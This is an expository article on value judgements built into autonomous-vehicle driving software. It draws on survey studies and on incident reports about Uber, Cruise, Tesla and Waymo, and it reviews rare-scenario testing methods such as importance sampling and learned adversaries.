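*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports the German survey behind the "continuous trolley problem", which asked the public to make this kind of choice. Each participant saw an automated car driving between two other road users and could move it to any of 99 positions. A collision with either road user was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total chance of a crash.

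When both neighbouring cars had one passenger, people put the automated car almost exactly in the middle. When one had more passengers, they moved the automated car towards the emptier one. On the fitted trend, they shifted it by about nine positions when the ratio was five passengers to one, compared with equal numbers. People who imagined themselves riding in the automated car shifted it by about eight, although leaving the middle made their own death more likely. People gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one passenger.

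Driving in the middle gives one person the same protection as five. Although it looks neutral, a programmer who chooses it has made a value judgement that most of these participants apparently didn't share. The survey can't establish what the rule should be, and participants only had to imagine the risk. Of the 4,104 people who started, 56% were excluded for failing the comprehension questions, which weakens the claim that the sample was representative. Those who remained do seem to have understood the task. When Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and asked 51 where a crash was least likely, their average answer was the middle.

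### Rewards over time

The braking example treats a stop as a single decision, whereas a real planner decides again a fraction of a second later. In *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), the political theorist Heather Roff argues that this makes trolley cases a poor guide to automated cars. She expects the cars to use a model in which the software can't observe its surroundings completely, keeps a set of probabilities about them, and chooses each action partly for what it makes possible later. The software may learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A *value function* then gives the total future reward it can expect from a situation:

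*V* = expected value of *r*₀ + *gr*₁ + *g*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *g*, which is usually just below 1, makes later rewards count less. The choice of *g* can also contain a value judgement. Suppose that slowing down near a school carries a penalty of 10 points for delay now, and that keeping speed creates a 2% chance of hitting a child ten seconds later, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Without discounting, the expected penalty for keeping speed is 20 points. With *g* = 0.99 per second, it is about 18 and the car slows down. With *g* = 0.9, it is only about 7 and the car keeps its speed, although both programs assign the same penalty to hitting a child.

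Roff stresses that engineers must decide how to weigh conflicting goals, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. The mathematical method they use for this can itself favour some kinds of behaviour. She also includes choices that no planner makes, such as whether the cars serve poor neighbourhoods with few shops.

She is right that the reward is a better place to look for values than a single dramatic swerve, but she goes too far in concluding that the trolley problem is a red herring. Someone has to decide how bad one collision is compared with another before the software can learn from the reward, and she points out that this choice can't be derived from mathematics alone.

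### Learning from human drivers

Developers can also train a planner on recordings of people driving. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. *Behaviour cloning* copies the drivers' actions directly. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward or cost function that would explain the drivers' actions, and the car then follows that function.

A common version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the probability that a driver chooses a manoeuvre as proportional to *e*^(−*cost*), so a manoeuvre with a cost one point lower is about 2.7 times as likely. The software adjusts the weights to make the manoeuvres people actually chose as probable as possible. If drivers regularly give up two seconds to leave a cyclist more room, the weight on closeness to cyclists rises.

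Developers no longer set each weight in the cost function, but they still choose which drivers and roads the software learns from and which features the function may contain. Software that copied average drivers would also copy their speeding outside schools.

The recordings may not determine the weights either, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If the recordings contain many scenes with a pedestrian risk below 1% or above 5%, but none in between, a braking threshold of 1% fits them as well as one of 5%. The learned planner's threshold may then come from the starting values or the training method rather than from the drivers' behaviour. This problem is greatest for rare scenes, because the recordings contain the fewest examples of them.

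*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes this problem in small vehicles that travel in pairs. The researchers fitted the weights to 900 samples from ten pairs of drivers. Because the drivers were almost always cruising, the fit would have assigned no penalty to standing still, so the researchers took a quarter of the samples from very low speeds.

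On the researchers' measure of fit, random choice scored −4.774, equal weights −3.786 and the learned weights −3.346. Equal weights therefore achieved 69% of the learned weights' improvement over random choice. The planner learned its weights from people, but the researchers then changed several by hand because a fit to single moments couldn't detect problems that build up during a journey, such as the vehicles spinning in place.

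Learned weights need careful reading for the same reason. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) models drivers at intersections without traffic signals and interprets the weight learned for each driver as sensitivity to safety, since drivers with lower weights drove faster. That is plausible, but the model's general weights all started at 1 and stayed close to it, with the safety weight ending at about 0.998. The paper takes this as a sign that the terms were already well balanced. It could also mean that the data had little influence on the weights.

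*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains a planner without any human examples, using a rule-based score for safety, progress and comfort. In such a system, whoever writes the score makes the value judgements. Adding progress to the training reward raised the planner's overall score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Because the final score uses the same measures as the reward, these gains show that the planner learned what it was rewarded for, but not that the reward balances the three goals correctly.

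Developers also make a value judgement when they choose which learned planner to use. *TreeIRL* (2025) compares several for city driving. On one set of scenarios, the TreeIRL planner and a rival that filters out apparently unsafe trajectories both had about half as many collisions as two other planners, while making the same progress. The rival was safer than TreeIRL and drove more like a human expert, but its ride was substantially less comfortable. A company that picks TreeIRL accepts some extra danger for a smoother ride, even if it never states how much risk comfort is worth.

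### Can anyone still inspect it?

Some learned planners keep a cost function that people can examine. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes a network that scores many places the car could go, instead of producing only a single path. It learns the scores from human driving, collision risk and departures from the road. An engineer can then see how the planner rated a path it didn't take. Earlier planners of this kind often drove worse than networks that produced a path directly, which gave developers a reason to give up transparency. The new design is meant to avoid this by scoring only places the car can reach. An engineer still can't tell from a high score alone how much of it comes from possible injury and how much from unusual driving.

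Value judgements can also be inferred from a car's behaviour. *Ethics2vec* (2025) takes ten rules for controlling a car's speed and calculates how each trades the risk of a crash against the risk of arriving late. The most cautious rules allow a little more crash risk only if it makes lateness far less likely. This method lets an inspector compare cars without reading their code. In the experiment, however, crash risk depended only on speed, and the researchers supplied the formula.

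A car on the road has to estimate risk itself, but a single network trained to turn camera images into steering and braking may contain no separate, readable risk estimate. An inspector could place a pedestrian at the kerb in a simulator and gradually change the scene until the car braked. Late braking could result from either a high penalty for needless stops or a poor prediction of what the pedestrian would do. The developer would also have trouble telling which, and would need to know before deciding what to retrain.

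## What have rare real events revealed about the software's rules?

Developers can check a car's logs to learn why it braked late, and federal investigators can request those logs after a serious crash. Investigation and recall reports are therefore the best public evidence of what driving software does in rare situations, and they sometimes identify the rule responsible.

One way to sort the faults is by what would have corrected the car's behaviour. If the software misidentified something in the scene or wrongly predicted where someone would go, the fault lies in perception, and the developer needs better sensing or prediction. If perception was good enough but a rule produced behaviour the developer never wanted, the developer has to rewrite the rule. If the rule worked as intended but critics object that the developer gave safety too little weight, the dispute is about a value judgement.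 A single crash can involve all three problems.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but the operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software labelled Herzberg from then on.

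| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying put |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying put |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying put |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying put, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

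Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. She was walking across the road the whole time, which a few successive positions would have shown. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

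The unstable labels were a perception fault, but the rule that erased the pedestrian's tracking history did more damage. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² each second. Even within those limits, the car needed only about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her crossing by the time it applied that label.

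The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had in effect written a rule for unavoidable crashes, and under it the car didn't brake hard. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

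Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. This is the same kind of value judgement as in the braking-threshold example, where a high penalty for needless stops makes a car keep driving. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in a system still under development. It was more critical of combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when that would only make a crash less severe. False alarms are a weaker justification for that rule, because the software had already spent a second checking and the hazard was still there.

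The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how the rule affected the impact speed. If the car had started braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency, but within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph, because building up to full braking would have taken most of the remaining time. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph, with less than a third of the energy of the actual impact.

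The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between commands from both. Volvo later simulated its system on 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track. The crash seems to have been unavoidable at that late stage mainly because of the limits Uber had set.

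Uber then changed nearly every rule involved. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften a crash, and kept Volvo's system on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. If so, the delay had achieved little, but the evidence is limited because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

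The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's earlier crash record would not have revealed the problem. In 33 of the 37 recorded crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her, according to Fortune (2024).

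Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says Exponent found that the car had accurately tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before they collided. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car could not have predicted the first collision and slowed only slightly before hitting her. Once that collision had thrown her into the Cruise car's lane, probably no driver could have avoided her. But Koopman's question about the Santa Monica crash still applies, because a pedestrian in the next lane is a reason to slow down before anyone hits her.

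The dragging was avoidable. Fox Business reports that the software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. The software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

The perception system failed first, but the rule to pull over after a collision made no allowance for such a failure. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because it clears the lane. It's a bad idea when a pedestrian was right beside the car a moment ago and the software can no longer locate her. A driver who felt the bump would probably have got out to look. Even if a person were trapped in only 1 of 100 such cases, staying put would be better, because blocking a lane needlessly in the other 99 would do much less harm than moving with someone trapped.

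In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay put after a similar collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

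The public evidence is less independent here than for Tempe. Cruise also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Koopman (2024) had to base his analysis of the crash on the two commissioned reports. Exponent's technical findings are still fairly credible because they embarrassed Cruise, which paid for them.

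### Tesla's rolling stops, 2020–2022

A Tesla feature drew a recall without any known crash. Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta required a human driver to supervise it, so it was not an ADS, but it did choose the car's speed at junctions. In October 2020 Tesla added a function that let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions, all of which had to hold:

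- The driver had enabled the function, and the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- Visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The software had no fault in the usual sense, because it did what Tesla designed it to do. The list reflects a value judgement by someone at Tesla that rolling through under these conditions was worth the risk to save the second or two that a full stop takes from that speed. But the conditions cover only the road users that the software detects. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the function treats the junction as empty, and a full stop would have given everyone more time to notice the mistake.

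Elon Musk said there were "no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022), and Tesla knew of no collisions linked to the function in the 15 months it had been available. Many people roll through empty junctions without harm, so the added risk may well have been small. But a driver who turned on the function imposed that risk on others at the junction, who could reasonably expect cars to obey the stop sign.

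After meeting with NHTSA twice in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function that allowed incomplete stops. In February 2023, it recalled nearly 363,000 cars at NHTSA's request (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, 2023). The recall notice again gave failing to stop completely as an example of the problem (Fortune, 2023).

### Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of it and down its other side while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, the school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymos as of late November,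 according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. In one, the Waymo passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to The Robot Report.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A Waymo would stop for a school bus, but if the software then determined that the car might be in the way of the bus, the car would drive on, even though the bus was still stopped with its lights flashing.

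This feature already existed, but the passes began only after an update, released on August 20, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The updated software sometimes wrongly determined that the Waymo was obstructing the bus. This error triggered the passes, but the deeper fault was in the rules, which ranked the instruction to get out of the way above the instruction to stay. The ranking looks like an oversight, since it is hard to believe that anyone at Waymo thought a bus's schedule mattered more than a child's safety. Waymo reversed the ranking in the recall.

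The fault was rare per mile. Waymo linked 12 police citations to it between September 25 and November 14, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The fault occurred more often than police cited it, but a test of a few hundred thousand ordinary miles could easily have missed it.

Waymo reported that none of the passes led to a collision, and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians. The Austin district recorded 19 passes and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. These 25 passes are too few to show that the risk is low. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision exclude only a collision risk above about 12% per pass.

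Waymo updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. According to The Robot Report, five of the Austin passes came after the company assured the district that it had fixed the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and that it could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking apps to keep away from buses.

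Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That average doesn't address the district's request, which concerned a few hours a day and a fault Waymo had acknowledged. Waymo's managers, not its software, made the value judgement that service during those hours was worth the remaining risk.

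NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on January 12, 2026, in which an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

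The car had behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer, but someone at Waymo had also decided that one answer was enough for the car to proceed. Waiting unnecessarily would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while driving past a bus that is loading could kill a child. The software could therefore require a second person to confirm a "No", or keep the car waiting for as long as its own cameras showed flashing lights.

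The passes continued after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reports. The lack of citations suggests an improvement, although part of that period fell in school holidays and a pass doesn't always lead to a citation.

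### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

Remote assistants also contributed to a failure three weeks before that pass in Austin. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across large parts of the city. Waymos stopped in the road, some in junctions, and added to the congestion until the company suspended service.

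Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car should go, and so many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 20 assistants each answer four requests a minute, so together they answer 80, and every car needs a confirmation after five minutes of driving. With 400 cars, requests arrive as fast as the assistants can answer them. With 800, each car gets an answer only once every ten minutes, so on average it drives for five minutes and then waits five minutes for an answer, blocking the road.

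The cars detected the dark signals correctly, and requesting confirmation before proceeding was a sensible precaution at a single dark signal. But the rule did not account for how many other cars were requesting confirmation at the same time. It also contained a value judgement, because Waymo had preferred a short wait to a small risk of a wrong move. That preference is reasonable when one car waits, but less so when hundreds do and an ambulance may be behind them. Waymo said it would give its cars information about wider outages so they could proceed with fewer confirmations.

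### Floods and roadworks, 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another fault, which Waymo reported in May. On faster roads, its cars might detect a lane too flooded to drive through and slow down without stopping. They could then enter the water and lose control.

The car can fail this way even when it has detected the water, so the fault lies in how it responds. A plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. If so, the software was trading off the risk to people in the Waymo against the risk to people behind it. Whoever sets that balance has to decide when the car should stop, given the depth of the water and the distance to the traffic behind.

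By April 20, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps to avoid the situation while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

Waymo also recalled software in June 2026 because it let cars enter areas closed for roadworks. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred its cars from freeways after similar cases. Both reports come from an article on the Albanian news site Albeu, *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), so the details need confirmation from American records.

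### Were these events foreseeable, and were any of them dilemmas?

| Event | Could the developer have foreseen it? | Did the car have to choose between victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing mid-block (Uber) | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian thrown into the car's path, then trapped (Cruise) | The throw, hardly; a person under the car, yes | No |
| Rolling through a stop sign (Tesla) | Yes, Tesla designed it | No |
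| Moving off to let a school bus through (Waymo) | The situation, yes; the conflict between rules, less easily | No |
| Wrong answer from a remote assistant (Waymo) | Yes | No |
| Dark signals across a city (Waymo) | Yes | No |
| Flooded lane on a fast road (Waymo) | Yes | No, but stopping and driving on may endanger different people |

Events often seem foreseeable in hindsight, so evidence from before the event counts for more. That evidence is strongest for Uber. Its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber trained its operators to expect this, but its software did not account for it. School buses commonly load children on weekday mornings, and San Francisco had had large power cuts before. The only event in the table that a careful engineer might reasonably not have planned for is the pedestrian being thrown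 into the Cruise car's path.

Most of these cases involved an unusual combination of ordinary things. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles, its new prediction software and a stopped bus, for example, caused trouble only together. De Gelder and Op den Camp's method would have been of limited help here, because it can't measure how two parts of a program will interact.

None of these events meets all three conditions for a trolley case. In Tempe the software registered a crash that it could not prevent within its limits, but it could only choose how hard to hit Herzberg. In the Cruise case, there was no other person the car could have hit instead. The value judgements in these cases were mostly between somebody's safety and a smoother or quicker journey. Uber got fewer needless stops, and Tesla's drivers saved a second or two at a junction. The flooded road comes closest to a choice between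 people, but there the car was dividing uncertain risks, as in the German survey about lane position.

Seven events are too few to show that dilemmas don't happen. Even if the seven were a random sample, finding no dilemmas among them would rule out only the possibility that dilemmas make up more than about a third of such events. The sample is far from random, since these events became public through a death, an injury, a traffic jam or a school district's persistence.

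Independent findings are even rarer. By April 2026, the NTSB had completed only two investigations of vehicles driven by an automated driving system, one of the Tempe crash and one of a 2017 shuttle crash in Las Vegas, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026). Its Austin investigation was still open. For most of the Waymo events, only the company has explained the cause.

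Koopman asks how anyone can be confident when a company says it has fixed a fault. Even an honest company would struggle to answer this in the school-bus case. Waymo's cars began passing school buses after the company changed its prediction software, which was separate from the rule that sent the cars past the bus. A later update could undo a repair in the same way, so Waymo would have to retest its cars around school buses after every release, including those unrelated to buses.

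## Can engineers find such flaws by searching for rare scenarios?

Waiting for a rare fault to appear on the road is slow. If an update introduces a fault that appears on average once in ten million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in late 2025, so this would take them 15 weeks, and by then the company may have released new software and have to start again. Deaths are rarer still. Liu and Feng (2022) write in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that showing a car is as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

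Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) points out that dangerous events are rare in simulations too. Engineers therefore search for dangerous scenes.

### Variations on recorded crashes

The simplest search starts from a real crash. Engineers rebuild it in a simulator, replace one of the drivers with their own software, and vary the speeds, distances and timing, as Volvo did with 20 versions of Elaine Herzberg's walk across the road in Tempe. In the basic form, an engineer picks the variations without using optimisation, and the output is a list of scenes that the car passed or failed.

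Crash reports can help engineers choose which scenes to test. Song and colleagues propose building test scenes from the order of events in past crashes, and Li and colleagues wrote rules that sort California's crash reports into 24 types of scene with 98.1% accuracy. Waymo's testing programme covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require an urgent evasive manoeuvre, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*.

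Engineers can also generate crash scenarios from recordings of uneventful driving. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025), an engineer chooses a type of collision, such as a left turn across the car's path, and the time left before impact. A trained model then turns the recording into a matching crash.

These tests stay close to recorded events. They are good for checking known dangers, but they could easily miss a conflict between two rules, like the one that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses.

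### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which de Gelder and Op den Camp used to test their reference driver, starts from a statistical model of ordinary traffic. The engineer replaces it with a second model in which dangerous behaviour is more common, runs *n* tests, and estimates the probability of a crash as

(1/*n*) × the sum, over all tests that crashed, of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability of scene *x* in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests. If a certain cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000 but in half of the tests, each test crash it causes counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The method chooses *q* so that the resulting estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic varies as little as possible between batches of tests.

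Tests can measure more than crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often a safety measure, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, falls below a threshold. It uses this measure instead of a verdict of correct or incorrect because of cases such as a car running a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on how much it endangers other people and how much weight one gives to the traffic rule. A threshold doesn't entirely remove this problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as a failure.

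Importance sampling works poorly when many road users are involved, because each test's correction, or weight, is a product of ratios, one for every choice each road user makes. Eight cars that each choose an action ten times a second make 1,000 choices in 12.5 seconds. If each ratio multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01, all 1,000 together multiply it by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few tests then dominate the estimate. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such methods could handle only short scenes with few other road users.

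### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to automated cars in 2018, searches for the most likely way to make a car fail. It uses a simulator, the driving software and a model of how probable various disturbances are, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. The search picks disturbances step by step. Its score rises if the run ends in a crash and falls with each improbable disturbance. It produces a sequence of events that leads to a crash, ideally the most probable such sequence.

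Suppose one crash happens only if a driver brakes unusually hard (one chance in 1,000) while a sensor misjudges the gap (one in ten). Another happens only if three drivers each do something with a one-in-1,000 chance. If the events are independent, the first crash has a one-in-10,000 chance and the second a one-in-a-billion chance, so the method favours the first. The method doesn't produce a crash rate, because the car may have thousands of less likely ways to fail.

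### Learned adversaries

Researchers can also train a neural network to drive the other cars and cause crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues let a network control the eight vehicles nearest to an automated car on a simulated three-lane highway. Ten times a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. The network received 20 points if the automated car crashed within 400 metres and nothing otherwise, so training optimised it for a high crash rate. This produced a driving policy that caused crashes, along with recordings of them.

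Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, failed at this task because almost every moment of driving was uninformative. After the researchers discarded the time steps with no danger, 99.3% of the total, the network learned to cause crashes.

A search can also find the same crash repeatedly. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by first looking for conflicts, which include situations not yet close to a collision, and then altering them until cars collide. On Apollo, Baidu's driving software, this produced up to 12 distinct types of collision in one run, which they report as twice the variety of the best earlier tools. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that its own tool found 53 collisions on Apollo and a rival found 30, most of them repeats, with 14 distinct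 collisions for its own tool and four for the rival. In both papers, the developers of the new tool ran the comparison.

### The speed-up claimed in 2023

Feng and colleagues got their main result by combining learned adversaries with importance sampling. The other cars drive normally most of the time, and the network selects when one of them should make a dangerous move. Because nearly all choices keep their natural probabilities, the estimate needs few corrections and stays stable with many vehicles on the road.

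The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the car's crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Learned adversaries | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
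| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

A real Lincoln drove on the tracks while its software reacted to simulated cars. The figure of 25 million comparison tests is a calculation, since nobody drove them. The speed-ups also count only the tests, not the computing needed to train the network.

The researchers call the method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same crash rate as their simulation of ordinary traffic. If that simulation is wrong about how often drivers cut in, the faster method will be wrong too. The method also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles' movements, not conditions such as weather. The Lincoln ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the researchers wrote at the time that no fully driverless cars were commercially available. Its results are weak evidence about today's robotaxis, though the technique could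 be used to test them.

### Simulators that generate the scene

Since then, developers have turned to *world models*, neural networks that predict how a scene will develop if the car takes a given path. As *ZYT-World* (2026) explains, the model generates camera images, the driving software responds, and the model uses the response to generate the next images. Small errors by the software can therefore build up as they would on a road, which can't happen when the software is tested on a recording.

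In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data, and Waymo says it can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of virtual ones. These are Waymo's own claims, and the number of virtual miles doesn't show how many faults Waymo found by simulating them.

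Xiaomi tests its driving software in a similar simulator. The benchmark scores in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) measure how closely the generated images and video resemble real ones. But a realistic video can still show the wrong outcome. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, dashcam footage from just before real accidents. The models often generated futures in which the collision never happened.

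The researchers blame the training data, in which nearly every risky encounter ended safely. A dangerous planner could pass its tests in a simulator with this bias. They trained a new model on a mixture of routine driving and accident videos, and report that it predicts imminent collisions more accurately and rarely predicts ones that don't happen. They also tried it on footage of a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of their research van, but a person was driving the van slowly, so this didn't test a car driving itself. The researchers made all the measurements themselves.

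World models can also have simpler limits. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) simulates 90 events, but other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Each simulation starts 1.2 seconds before the event, so the car has almost no time to show the kind of early caution that Koopman wanted outside the school in Santa Monica.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main problem is that a search rewarded only for crashes can produce unavoidable ones. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, three cars surrounded the automated car and left it nowhere to go, so the crash is not evidence of how good or bad its software is. In another, the automated car swerved away from a vehicle cutting in and hit one alongside. That crash would reveal a fault if braking could have prevented it.

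*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that most methods of generating critical tests ignore what the tested car can do, and so produce scenes it can't possibly handle. A tool that causes more crashes than its rival is therefore not necessarily better. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues tried to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones automatically, so that engineers could concentrate on defects in the planner. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Tran, Riviere and colleagues proposed benchmarks that formally define which crashes are avoidable.

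A quick check can mislead. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The required stopping distance is

*d* = *v*²/(2 × 6.5 m/s²) + 1.5 m

For a stationary car this is 1.5 metres, so a car waiting at a red light with two metres of clear road in front would count as able to avoid a truck that hits it from behind. The paper calls the check weak evidence and no substitute for a fuller analysis.

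### Collisions that different settings would avoid

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Calò, Arcaini and colleagues suggest a better remedy. They count a collision as avoidable if the same planner would have avoided it with a different configuration, so no expert has to judge the scene. They tested a planner from an industrial partner and reconfigured it by changing the weights in its cost function.

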